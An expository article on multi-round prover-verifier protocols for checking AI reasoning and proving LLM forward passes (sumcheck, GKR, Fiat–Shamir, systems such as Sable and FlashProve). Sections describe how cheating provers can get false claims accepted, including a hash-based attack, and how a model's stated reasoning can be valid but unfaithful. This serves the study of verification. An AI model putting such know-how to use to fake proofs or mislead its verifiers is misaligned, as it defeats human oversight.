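# Multi-round prover-verifier protocols for certifying neural network reasoning

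## What a prover can show a verifier, and what extra rounds add

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weaker, trusted verifier and tries to convince it that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, checks the replies and decides whether to accept the claim. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai presented a closely related one at the same conference. For most of the time since, researchers have studied it mainly in cryptography and complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them.

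Neural networks give the idea a new use because they often put people in the verifier's position. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes a typical case. A powerful AI system can write code for hard programming tasks, but nobody can follow how the system works. A weaker system that people trust has to decide whether the code meets the specification. It could not have written the code itself, so it has to get the information it needs by questioning the powerful system.

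### The two guarantees

A round is one question from the verifier and one reply from the prover. The verifier may use randomness to choose its questions, and its total running time must be polynomial in the length of the input, that is, below some fixed power of that length.

A protocol (the rules of the exchange) then needs two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest prover who follows the rules gets the verifier to accept with high probability. Soundness means that if the claim is false, no prover gets the verifier to accept except with small probability. The soundness error is the highest probability with which any cheating prover can get a false claim accepted. Authors differ on how small the errors must be. Hammond and Adam-Day require only that the chance of rejecting a true claim and the chance of accepting a false one add up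 to less than 1. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allows at most 1/3 for each. The choice matters little because a verifier can reduce both errors by running the protocol several times.

Completeness requires one good prover to exist, while soundness covers every possible prover. A verifier who relies on soundness therefore doesn't need to assume anything about the prover's motives, because the guarantee is the same whether the prover is malicious, broken or honestly mistaken.

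In a proof, in the strict sense, soundness holds against every prover, even one with unlimited computing power, while in an argument it holds only against provers with limited computing time. Arguments usually get their soundness from cryptography. For instance, a prover might send a commitment, a short message that fixes a long string so that the prover cannot change it later. A prover with unlimited time could search for a second string that fits the same message, and finding one would break the guarantee.

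### Two graphs and a coin

The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if the points of one can be relabelled so that its lines match the other's exactly. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover sends the relabelling and the verifier checks it. Proving that they are not isomorphic is harder, because a prover who reports that every relabelling failed gives the verifier nothing to check. Shu and colleagues note that nobody knows a general certificate for this, meaning a single message that a verifier could check efficiently.

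Take six numbered points. In graph A the lines form one hexagon, and in graph B they form two separate triangles. Both graphs have six lines and every point touches two of them, so simple counting does not tell them apart. The prover claims that A and B are not isomorphic, and the two parties proceed like this:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and picks A or B accordingly.
2. The verifier shuffles the numbers on the points, choosing at random among the 720 possible orders, and sends the prover the resulting list of lines.
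3. The prover replies "A" or "B".
4. The verifier accepts if the reply matches the coin.

When the claim is true, the prover can always answer correctly, because the hexagon has one connected piece and the pair of triangles has two, however the verifier renumbers them.

Now suppose the claim is false because B is also a hexagon, with its points numbered differently. Six numbered points can form 60 different hexagons, and a random shuffle makes each equally likely, whichever graph the verifier started from. The list the prover receives therefore reveals nothing about the coin flip, so the prover can only guess and has exactly a one-half chance of being right. More computing power does not help, which makes this a proof rather than an argument. If the verifier plays 20 times with fresh coin flips and accepts only if all 20 replies are correct, the soundness error falls to 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in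 1,048,576.

(With six points the verifier could of course look for itself. The protocol becomes useful on large, tangled graphs where the verifier has no efficient way to tell. The steps and the odds stay the same.)

This game works only if the verifier keeps its coin hidden, because a prover who saw the coin could always answer correctly. Theorists say that such a protocol uses private coins; in a public-coin protocol, the prover sees every toss. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that public coins can replace private ones in any interactive proof with at most two more rounds, even though this game makes public coins look much weaker.

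For graphs, the replacement works by counting pairs, each made of a graph isomorphic to A or B and a relabelling that leaves that graph unchanged. On six points, there are 1,440 such pairs if A and B are not isomorphic and 720 if they are. The verifier publicly draws a random test that any given pair has about a 1 in 2,880 chance of passing, and asks the prover for a pair that passes. Such a pair exists for at most 25% of tests if there are 720 pairs and at least 37% if there are 1,440, so the verifier can tell the two cases apart by repeating this enough times with new tests. Seeing the coins doesn't help the prover, because it can't produce a passing pair if none exists.

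A protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it beyond the truth of the claim, meaning that the verifier could have produced a near-identical record of the conversation without the prover.

Completeness requires only that a good prover exist, not that any actual AI model can be that prover. To test whether models can, Shu and colleagues built 100 cases in which an AI agent must convince a fixed verifier program, and ran ten models on them. In 36 cases the agent submits a single certificate, and 40 others, including graph non-isomorphism, take several rounds. Averaged over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol passed 25 of the 36 single-certificate cases and 21 of the 40 multi-round cases. The weaker GPT-5.6-Terra passed about 20 and 9.

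Some of the failures were mathematical, but many were clerical. In 8 of the 40 multi-round cases, Sol found the right method but did not get the verifier to accept, and the same happened to Terra in 7. Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's passes from 9 to 14. Hints about how each instance was built raised them to 22. All the claims in these cases were true, so the experiment measures how well models perform as honest provers. The resistance to cheating comes from the mathematics, with a soundness error of at most 1 in 2²³.

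### Asking again and following up

The verifier asks the same kind of question in all 20 repetitions of the graph game, and no question depends on an earlier reply. It could therefore send 20 shuffled graphs in one message and receive 20 replies in another. Repetition makes the verifier more confident of something it could already check, and this does not require extra rounds.

Extra rounds help more when each question depends on the last reply. Suppose the prover claims that the first player can force a win in some board game within 40 moves. A certificate would have to list a reply to everything the opponent might do. If the opponent has ten options on each of 20 turns, the list covers 10²⁰ lines of play, too many for any verifier to read. With multiple rounds, the verifier can play the opponent one move at a time and see only the replies to the moves it made.

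That shortens the proof, though by itself it is a poor test. The claim might fail on a single line of play among the 10²⁰, and a verifier choosing moves at random would almost certainly miss it. The remedy, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found and Adi Shamir extended, is to rewrite the claim as a statement about polynomials over a large set of numbers. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. If the prover gives a false polynomial and the verifier then picks a random point, the prover is almost always left with a new false claim to defend about that point. The claims get simpler round by round, until the verifier can compute the last one for itself and catch the lie. (The sumcheck protocol is the basic form of this technique.)

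The protocol works because the prover must commit to each polynomial before it learns the random point where the verifier will check it. A prover that knew all the points in advance could choose false polynomials that agree with the true ones at those points.

### What each kind of exchange can check

Complexity theorists have worked out which claims each arrangement can handle, assuming a prover of unlimited power.

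| Arrangement | Class of checkable claims |
|---|---|
| One certificate, verifier tosses no coins | NP |
| Any constant number of rounds, verifier tosses coins | AM |
| A number of rounds that grows polynomially with the input | PSPACE: everything a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory |
| Two provers who cannot communicate | NEXP: claims with certificates of up to exponential length |

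If the verifier uses no randomness, extra rounds don't extend what can be proved beyond NP. The prover can predict every question the verifier will ask, so it can send the whole conversation in advance as a certificate.

With coins, a single round seems to let the prover establish more claims, as the graph example suggests, but a second or a tenth round adds none. Babai and Shlomo Moran proved this collapse, mainly by swapping the order of two messages. Suppose the prover sends a message of *m* bits and the verifier then tosses coins to check it. The verifier can repeat the check until any one message supporting a false claim passes with probability below 1 in 2^(*m*+2). There are only 2^*m* possible messages, so with probability above 3/4 the coins rule out all of them. The verifier can therefore toss first and let the prover see the result. Such swaps let neighbouring messages merge until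 only two remain: the coins and a reply. Each swap makes the messages longer by a polynomial factor, so their length stays polynomial over a fixed number of swaps but may not if the number of swaps grows with the input. The argument therefore works only for a fixed number of rounds.

When the number of rounds can grow with the input, the claims that have interactive proofs (the class IP) are exactly those in PSPACE. Using polynomials, Shamir showed that every claim in PSPACE has an interactive proof. The converse is simpler to prove. Given a claim and a verifier, a computer can calculate the best possible prover's chance of success by going through every continuation of the conversation, averaging over the verifier's coin flips and taking the maximum over the prover's replies. This takes enormous time but little memory, because the computer only needs to store one line of conversation at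 a time.

Adding a second prover extends what the verifier can check. The provers may agree on a story beforehand, but they cannot talk once the questions start. The verifier asks one a series of questions and checks some of the replies with the other, who does not know what else was asked. To stay consistent, the pair must in effect answer from one fixed document, which may be exponentially long and which the verifier samples at a few points. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that this arrangement works for every problem in NEXP. Fortnow recalls in *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, that when he wrote his doctoral thesis in 1989 nobody knew whether a second prover would help at all. The extra power depends on the provers being isolated, which whoever runs them must ensure because no calculation by the verifier can guarantee it.

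Hammond and Adam-Day use the same classes to rank protocols for neural networks, including protocols in which the verifier's questions are learned. A single message from prover to verifier gives NP, their own multi-round protocol gives PSPACE, and a version with two provers gives NEXP. These are upper limits for ideal provers and verifiers, and trained networks may fall well short of them.

Each class in the table contains the one before it. NP and NEXP have been known for decades to differ, so at least one of the containments between them must be strict. AI systems have settled a long list of open problems over the past year, but as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have proved which containment is strict.

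The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can efficiently decide every claim that has an efficiently checkable certificate. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Fortnow writes that the problem is still open and that there are no good approaches to it. No one has therefore proved that AM is larger than NP either. If P equalled NP, AM would equal P too, so a proof that AM is larger than NP would also prove that P and NP differ.

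The nearest thing to a breakthrough came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-generated proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, said the result raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. His confidence had fallen from 97% after the same two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long hard NP problems must take to solve. But according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the new result offers no technique for separating the traditional classes. Presumably it doesn't help separate AM from PSPACE either.

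There is at least indirect evidence on that step. If constant-round proofs could handle even the claim that a logical formula has no solution, an infinite tower of classes above NP would collapse into AM, and most theorists would find that very surprising. As for the top of the table, Fortnow in October described the difference between PSPACE and NEXP as something that he and his colleagues believe. (Researchers did show this year that one prover and two differ when everyone can consult a suitable outside oracle, but this leaves the original question open.)

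Whether these complexity classes differ has limited bearing on checking a neural network. A given protocol's guarantees hold either way, though it remains unproved that no simpler exchange could do the same job. A network's forward pass, the layer-by-layer computation of its output from its input, is also not a hard problem in this sense, since a verifier with enough hardware could rerun it. A protocol can instead save the verifier work. The useful standard is a doubly efficient protocol, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work than the computation itself.

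Arguments are the exception, because their soundness rests on cryptography, which assumes that certain problems are hard. Fortnow points out that an efficient algorithm showing that P = NP would break cryptography. Protocols built on cryptographic commitments would then fail, though the graph protocol would still work.

### Five claims about a network

A protocol is sound only with respect to a particular claim. Suppose a network reads a program and its specification, answers that the program meets the specification, and adds a paragraph of reasoning. Someone might want to certify at least five things here.

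1. The answer is right. The code does meet the specification. This is a claim about the code, and a prover could establish it without mentioning the network.
2. The stated network produced the answer. A particular set of weights, run on this particular input, gives "yes". This is a claim about arithmetic. It can be true of a bad network, and it is false if the provider quietly ran a cheaper model, even one that got the answer right.
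3. The decision used certain internal features. Perhaps the output depended on how the network represented the program's loops, and not on a comment in the code reading "tested and approved". Before anyone can check this they have to say what "used" means, for example by specifying how the output should change when somebody alters the feature.
4. The written argument is valid. Each step of the paragraph follows from the steps before it and from the stated premises.
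5. The written argument is faithful. The paragraph describes the process that in fact produced the answer.

A protocol that verifies one of these claims does not verify the others. The network could say "yes" because of the comment, then write a flawless demonstration that the code is correct. The answer would be right, the stated network would have produced it, and the argument would be valid but not faithful. If the network instead wrote "I accept this code because a comment says that someone tested it", the argument might be faithful, but it would be a bad argument and the code could be broken.

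Checking an argument can be a way of checking an answer, because a valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion. A proof of the forward pass establishes that the network outputs "yes", but it doesn't settle the questions about features and faithfulness. Although the weights and the input fix every number inside the network, a verifier who wants to learn about features would need a second claim, stated just as exactly, about what those numbers show.

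The five differ most in how exactly they can be stated. An interactive proof needs a definite set of true claims, because soundness is undefined without one. Arithmetic determines that set for the forward pass, and a formal specification determines it for a program. Hammond and Adam-Day, however, deliberately consider tasks that people cannot practically specify formally, so the verifier has to learn from labelled examples what counts as correct. Faithfulness is harder still to state exactly, because it depends on whether a text matches a process inside a machine. Somebody has to decide which descriptions of that process count as true before a verifier can catch a prover giving a false one.

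## Proving a forward pass with the sumcheck protocol

Users of a hosted language model cannot tell which model wrote the text they receive. A routing service might have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker might have altered the text in transit. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives both as reasons for wanting a proof. The provider can publish a commitment to its weights and then prove that each response came from a forward pass with those weights. A forward pass is mostly multiplication and addition, and many systems for proving forward passes build on the sumcheck protocol.

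### From a list of numbers to a polynomial

Suppose a single neuron has four inputs with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and receives the activations 2, 0, 1 and 5 (the outputs of the neurons before it). The prover claims that the dot product is 25, which is correct because 1·2 + 2·0 + 3·1 + 4·5 = 25. All arithmetic here is modulo 101, so 101 counts as 0 and 102 as 1. Because 101 is prime, the numbers from 0 to 100 form a field, which means that one can divide by any of them except 0.

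We label the four positions with the bit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The multilinear extension of a list is the only polynomial that takes the list's values at these labels and has degree at most 1 in each variable. The weights have the extension *w*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + *y*, and *w*(1, 0) = 3 is the third weight. The activations have the extension *a*(*x*, *y*) = 2 − *x* − 2*y* + 6*xy*. A list of 2ⁿ numbers needs *n* variables.

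The polynomials also have values at points that don't correspond to any entry in the list, such as *w*(7, 3) = 18, and these extra values make errors easy to find. Suppose the last weight were 5 instead of 4. The two lists would differ in only one of four entries, so comparing them at a random entry would reveal the change 25% of the time. But the extension changes by *xy*, which is zero only where *x* or *y* is zero. This happens at 201 of the 10,201 points, so comparing the extensions at a random point reveals the change 98% of the time. With a million weights and a large field, a random point would almost always reveal the change, while a random entry would almost never do so.

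### Two rounds for one neuron

The prover's claim is that *w*(*x*, *y*)·*a*(*x*, *y*), added up over the four labels, gives 25. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The prover adds up over *y* only, keeps *x* as a variable *X*, and sends the result, 2 + 13*X* + 8*X*².
2. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 23, add to 25. It then picks a random challenge, say 7, and works out that the polynomial equals 81 there (485 modulo 101). The prover now has to show that the two products with *x* = 7 add to 81.
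3. The prover sends −75 + 595*Y* + 40*Y*².
4. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 26 and 55 modulo 101, add to 81. It picks a second challenge, say 3, where the polynomial equals 50.
5. What remains is the claim that *w*(7, 3)·*a*(7, 3) = 50. The verifier computes the two factors itself, 18 and 14, and their product is 252, or 50 modulo 101. It accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims 26. The true first polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add to 25, so the prover must send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at two points at most, and the prover can choose one that reaches this limit. For example, it could send 28 + 25*X* + 46*X*², whose values at 0 and 1 add to 26 and which matches the true polynomial at 2 and 3. If the verifier happens to pick 2 or 3, the claim the prover has to defend from then on is true, so the verifier won't catch the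 original false claim. If the verifier picks 7, the false polynomial gives 33 where the true one gives 81, and the prover has to defend another false claim. In the second round, at most two challenges would let the prover escape, and after that the verifier computes the answer itself. The false claim therefore survives with probability at most 2/101 + 2/101 = 4/101, or about 4%.

Replacing 101 with the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 reduces this to about 4 in 2⁶¹, or 1 in 6 × 10¹⁷. The argument is unchanged, and the messages grow only because each number takes 61 bits instead of 7.

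In general, with *n* variables and degree at most *d* in each, the protocol takes *n* rounds and has a soundness error of at most *nd* divided by the size of the field, provided the prover sends each polynomial before seeing that round's challenge. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, proved its completeness and soundness in the proof assistant Isabelle, which checked every step. They say they know of no earlier machine-checked analysis of a proof system whose number of rounds grows with the input. Their theorem uses the polynomial's total degree, which is 3 for *w*·*a* and gives the looser bound 6/101. They note that using the degree in each variable gives a tighter bound, which here is the 4/101 above.

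### Whole matrices

The protocol saves the verifier no work for a single neuron. To compute *w*(7, 3) and *a*(7, 3), the verifier must read all eight numbers, and it could have computed the dot product in the same time. The protocol does save work for matrices, because multiplying them takes far more work than reading them.

Suppose the prover claims that *C* is the product of the matrices *A* and *B*. Each entry of *C* is a dot product like the neuron's, but the verifier doesn't check them one by one. It picks a random point (*r*, *s*) and asks about the extension of *C* there, a value that mixes all the entries. If even one entry is wrong, this value is almost certainly wrong too. It also satisfies

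*C*(*r*, *s*) = sum over *k* of *A*(*r*, *k*)·*B*(*k*, *s*),

where the letters now stand for the extensions. One sumcheck over *k* settles this, and it ends with the verifier needing one value of *A* and one of *B*.

Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight language model with 32.5 billion parameters, shows how much this saves. Each of its 64 layers includes a matrix product that turns 5,120 numbers per token (a word or piece of a word) into 27,648. For 4,096 tokens, that product takes 580 billion multiplications. The sumcheck over *k* takes 13 rounds, because 5,120 is padded to 2¹³, the next power of two. Besides the multiplication itself, the prover does work roughly proportional to the number of entries in *A* and *B*, about 160 million. The soundness error, including the chance that (*r*, *s*) hides a wrong entry, is at most 53 divided by the size of the field.

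### Layer by layer to the input

A network has many such steps in a row, and the verifier needs only the result of the last one. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed how to chain sumchecks through a layered computation. Their protocol, called GKR after their initials, is the classic doubly efficient proof. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) applies it to transformers, the networks behind most language models, and treats each layer of the network as a layer of arithmetic.

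Write *V* for the values in one layer and *U* for the values in the layer that feeds it. Each value *V*(*z*) is the sum or the product of two values of *U*, so

*V*(*z*) = sum over *b* and *c* of add(*z*, *b*, *c*)·(*U*(*b*) + *U*(*c*)) + mult(*z*, *b*, *c*)·*U*(*b*)·*U*(*c*).

Here add(*z*, *b*, *c*) is 1 if position *z* adds the values at *b* and *c*, and 0 otherwise, and mult works the same way for products. The verifier starts from a claim about the output layer's extension at a random point. A sumcheck turns it into a claim that involves *U* at two random points. The verifier can't compute those two values without redoing the layer, so it accepts the prover's values for now, uses random coefficients to merge them into one claim about *U*, and repeats the procedure one layer down. After the last layer, it has a claim about the input, which it can check directly.

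A layer with 2ᵏ values takes about 2*k* rounds. A computation with *D* layers and *S* total operations takes at most about 2*D* log *S* rounds. The verifier's time is proportional to the number of rounds plus the length of the input, and with the best algorithms the prover's time is proportional to *S*. Checking 100 million operations, arranged in 100 layers of a million each, would take about 4,000 rounds, with a few operations for the verifier in each. These bounds require the wiring to be regular enough that the verifier can quickly evaluate add and mult at a random point, as the wiring of a neural network usually is.

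The protocol is weak on deep computations, since a long chain of small steps leaves the verifier with as much work as before. Text generation looks like such a chain, because the model runs once per token and each run needs the previous token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system from MoonMath.ai, avoids this problem because the reply is already complete when the prover starts. The prover can feed the prompt and reply through the network together in one pass and show, for each position, that the network would have chosen the token that comes next.

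### Rounding, exponentials and wraparound

Real networks also round numbers, take exponentials and pick the largest of several values. None of these operations is a low-degree polynomial, and the elements of a finite field have no natural order by size. Floating-point results also change slightly with the order of additions and the number of requests the hardware processes at once. These small differences can change a token, which can change all the text after it. Solberg therefore replaces the network with a function on integers in which every rounding has exactly one correct result.

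The prover handles rounding by supplying the result and then justifying it. To show that 25 divided by 8 rounds to 3, it supplies the quotient 3 and the remainder 1. The verifier checks by arithmetic that 25 = 8·3 + 1. It must also check that the remainder lies between −4 and 3, so the prover shows that the remainder appears in a table of allowed values. Exponentials work the same way, with a table that pairs each input with its correctly rounded output.

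Sumcheck can verify table lookups too. Suppose the table contains the numbers 0 to 7, and the computation looks up 1 once and 3 twice. The prover commits to these counts, and the verifier picks a random *Z* and tests whether the sum of 1/(*Z* − value) over the lookups equals the sum of count/(*Z* − entry) over the table. If the computation had looked up 9, the first sum would contain 1/(*Z* − 9), which no combination of table entries can reproduce, so the two sums would differ at almost every *Z*. The prover adds the fractions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs until one sum remains, and uses GKR to prove that this tree of additions is correct.

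Modulo 101, 101 copies of 1/(*Z* − 9) add up to zero, so a prover could look up a forbidden value 101 times undetected. Sable works modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, and its largest proof for Qwen2.5-32B makes 720 billion lookups. Solberg therefore splits them into 726 batches, each with fewer lookups than the prime.

Ordinary sums can also wrap around. In the toy example, a neuron's dot product of 126 would be indistinguishable from 25. Sable's matrix products add at most 2¹⁵ terms, each between −127² and 127², so their absolute values stay below 2²⁹, well under the prime, which is close to 2³¹. Every other step needs a similar bound, and Solberg proves one for each.

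This exactness makes the model less accurate. On standard Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) is 8.3% higher. Two common ways of compressing the model to 8 bits raise perplexity by only 0.7% and 1.6%. The loss on whole tasks is smaller. The integer version scores 81.8% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% compared with 88.6% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. A proof covers only the integer version, so a provider that wants to prove its answers has to serve that version.

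### Fixing the weights in advance

In GKR, the verifier has to read the input, which includes the weights. A verifier with a laptop can't read 32.5 billion weights for every question, and a provider may not want to hand them over. Instead, the prover commits to the weights once. When the protocol ends in a claim about the value of the weights' extension at a random point, the prover shows that the extension of the committed weights has that value.

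The simplest commitment is a Merkle tree. The prover hashes the values in small groups, then hashes pairs of those hashes until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any value changes the root. To reveal one value, the prover sends it along with the hashes needed to recompute the root. But the verifier in the toy example needs *w*(7, 3) = 18, which the prover cannot reveal this way because it is not one of the weights.

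The prover computes the value of the extension by repeatedly folding the list of weights. Each fold halves the list. With the challenge 7, the prover replaces the weights 1 and 3 by (1 − 7)·1 + 7·3 = 15, and the weights 2 and 4 by (1 − 7)·2 + 7·4 = 16. With the challenge 3, it then replaces 15 and 16 by (1 − 3)·15 + 3·16 = 18, which is the value of the extension.

The verifier still has to check that the prover folded correctly, while looking at only a few positions. Such spot checks would probably miss a single changed number, so the prover first encodes the list with a Reed–Solomon code. In Sable, this doubles the list's length and ensures that the encodings of any two different lists differ in more than half of their positions. Folding the encoded list has the same effect as folding the list itself. The prover commits to each folded version as it goes, and the verifier checks at 153 random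 positions that each version follows from the one before.

Sumcheck and GKR are sound against provers with unlimited computing power as long as the verifier reads the input itself. If the verifier relies on a commitment to the input instead, the proof becomes an argument, meaning it is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

Solberg has the verifier take the root from a public registry, because if the server supplied it, the proof would show only that some fixed set of weights produced the answer. For an open-weight model, anyone can check the registry's root by recomputing it. The verifier also needs the entire token sequence, including any system prompt that the provider puts before the user's text, since otherwise the proof may concern a different question. An accepted proof then establishes that the integer model with those weights gives exactly this reply to exactly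 this prompt, stops where it should, and uses randomness that the provider did not choose. It does not establish what the intermediate activations mean, which a later section discusses.

Sable does not hide the weights, because each proof reveals a small random sample of the encoded list. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would let someone reconstruct the whole model. Sable is therefore unsuitable for closed models unless someone adds a layer that hides the sample.

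### Removing the rounds by hashing

A proof with this many sumchecks requires many challenges from the verifier. Solberg counts 506,000 for a 4,096-token pass through Qwen2.5-32B. If each one needed its own exchange over a connection with a 50-millisecond delay, the protocol would take seven hours, and only the verifier who took part would have any reason to believe the result.

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way around this in 1986. The verifier in these protocols contributes only random numbers, so a hash function can generate them instead. The prover computes each challenge by hashing the whole conversation so far, including the message it has just written, and sends the finished transcript as one message. Anyone can then recompute the hashes and run the verifier's checks. In the neuron example, the prover would hash the claim together with 2 + 13*X* + 8*X*² to get its first challenge.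 It still can't fit the polynomial to the challenge, because any change to the polynomial produces a new challenge.

A live verifier gives a cheating prover only one attempt, but a prover that gets its challenges from a hash function can keep changing its false polynomial until it gets a challenge that lets it pass. Modulo 101, this takes about 50 attempts. With a field of size 2⁶¹ it takes about 2⁶⁰, and the world's Bitcoin miners compute far more hashes than that every second. A field of that size is therefore large enough with a live verifier but too small when a hash function replaces the verifier. Sable draws its challenges from fields with about 2¹²⁴ and 2²⁴⁸ elements. Solberg reports an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, taking into account a 30-bit puzzle that the prover has to solve, so even 2⁶⁰ attempts would succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁴³.

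Leaving values out of the hash can also break the protocol's security. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues mention a published description of the method that omitted certain values from the hash, which made several implementations vulnerable.

### A proof of a false statement

Programmers can fix a bug like forgetting a value. A deeper problem is that the security analysis usually treats the hash function as a random oracle, which returns random answers and has no inner workings. A real hash function is a short program, and the computation being proved can contain that program.

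Researchers had known for more than twenty years that this gap can break a protocol, but their only examples were protocols designed to fail. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found an attack on a standard protocol, a GKR-based argument in which the prover also commits to part of the input. For any hash function, they can construct a computation and a false statement about its output, along with a proof of that statement that the verifier accepts.

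The numbers from the neuron example illustrate this. Suppose the prover claims that a computation outputs 0, 0, 0, 0. In GKR, the verifier first asks for the output's extension at a random point, say (7, 3). The extension of the list 3, 2, 0, 0 at that point is 3·12 − 2·18 = 0, the same as for the all-zero list. A computation that contains the hash function can compute the challenge (7, 3) from its own input and then output 3, 2, 0, 0. The prover's claim is then false, but the verifier checks the output only at (7, 3), where the two extensions agree. The prover follows the protocol honestly from there down to the input, and every check passes.

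The three researchers also showed that an attacker can rewrite the program for any computation so that it still produces the same results, but the verifier accepts a proof of whatever output the attacker chooses. Whether a proof is trustworthy can therefore depend on how the program is written as well as on what it computes.

For a neural network, the attack seems to require influence over the design. If the verifier takes the network's structure and weights from a public registry, the server can't insert a hash computation, and a model trained on text presumably doesn't compute one by accident. This argument is plausible but unproven, since Solberg's analysis relies on an ideal hash function. A provider who designed the network, the integer version and the proof system together would deserve more suspicion. One defence is to choose a hash function too complex for the computation to evaluate.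 A live verifier that tosses its own coins doesn't face the problem, and a later section describes how resetting the prover between questions can remove the need for cryptography.

The attack also does not break plain sumcheck. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues count it among the few interactive proofs whose hashing step can be justified without a random oracle. The vulnerability arises when the prover can commit to inputs of its own choosing, which efficient proofs about networks generally allow.

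### What the proofs cost

Proving times have fallen quickly. In 2024 the system zkLLM took 803 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU) to prove a 2,048-token pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. The system in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor for a much smaller model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. By November 2026 two systems, Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, could handle models of a size that companies deploy. FlashProve also hides the weights.

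The first row below comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), which compares its own method with zkLLM on a smaller model. The FlashProve row combines Solberg's figures with a verification time from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on an alternative that needs less computation. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

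| System | Model and workload | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388.3 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s | Anchuri and colleagues |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters (16.2 billion per token), 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 18.8 MB per prompt | about 21 s per prompt | Solberg; *Maverick* |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | Solberg |
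| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s | Solberg |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30.5 billion parameters (3.3 billion per token), 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s | Solberg |

Each of these ran on a single GPU, but the GPUs differed. Per parameter and token, Sable's proofs of Qwen2.5-32B are 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM's, which Solberg attributes partly to newer hardware. The times exclude the commitment to the weights, which a provider makes once per model and which took FlashProve 2,324 seconds.

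The two newer systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's most likely next word after a 1,024-token text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it would accept a reply that the provider had cut short. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the stopping point. This comparison comes from Solberg, who has an interest in it. In FlashProve's favour, it hides the weights, and the proof checker Lean has verified that its protocol is sound, though not that the program running it is.

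Other designs make different tradeoffs. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each part of a layer separately, without sumcheck. Each part's proof is under 4 kB, but one of the two parts in each layer takes about 6.3 seconds to prove. The experiments used layers at most 768 numbers wide, while Qwen2.5-32B's are 5,120 wide.

Proving a reply with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating it with the same integer model. At public GPU prices, the proof for the 4,096-token case costs 6.4 cents, which is cheap for an audit but expensive if added to every request.

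The forward pass involves over 10¹⁴ multiplications, while the verifier does only about 11 million multiplications in the larger field plus 4.2 million hash steps. Checking the proof doesn't necessarily save time, though. The GPU that took 92.5 seconds to make the proof can run the integer model on the same text in 1.86 seconds, while the verifier needs 18.8 seconds on one processor core. Most of the verifier's time goes on slow interpreted code, and Solberg estimates that a fully compiled verifier would need a few seconds. Even so, someone who has a suitable GPU and a copy of the weights can rerun the model instead. The proof is for people who lack one or the other, and because Sable reveals the weights, for now that mainly means people without the hardware.

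A client that prepares in advance can get a similar assurance with much less computation. In *Maverick*, the server only runs ordinary inference, and the client checks the matrix products itself using stored projections of the weights. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB, the client stores 3.3 GB. The check appears to convince only the client that runs it, whereas anyone can verify a Sable or FlashProve proof at any later time.

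### Checking one random path

The method that Anchuri and colleagues published in March 2026 cuts the prover's work much further by not checking every step. The prover commits to all the activations of a forward pass with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer, and the prover reveals its activation, the activations of all the neurons that feed it, and the weights connecting them. The verifier checks that the neuron's activation follows from the other revealed values. It then picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, continuing layer by layer back to the input. In practice, the verifier can choose the entire path at once, so the exchange takes only three messages: the commitment, the random path and the revealed values.

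Checking a few neurons scattered at random fails. In the experiments, the traces of two different models usually conflicted only in the late layers, so a scattered check would often miss the conflict. A complete path has to cross the late layers, and it ends at the input, which the prover can't change.

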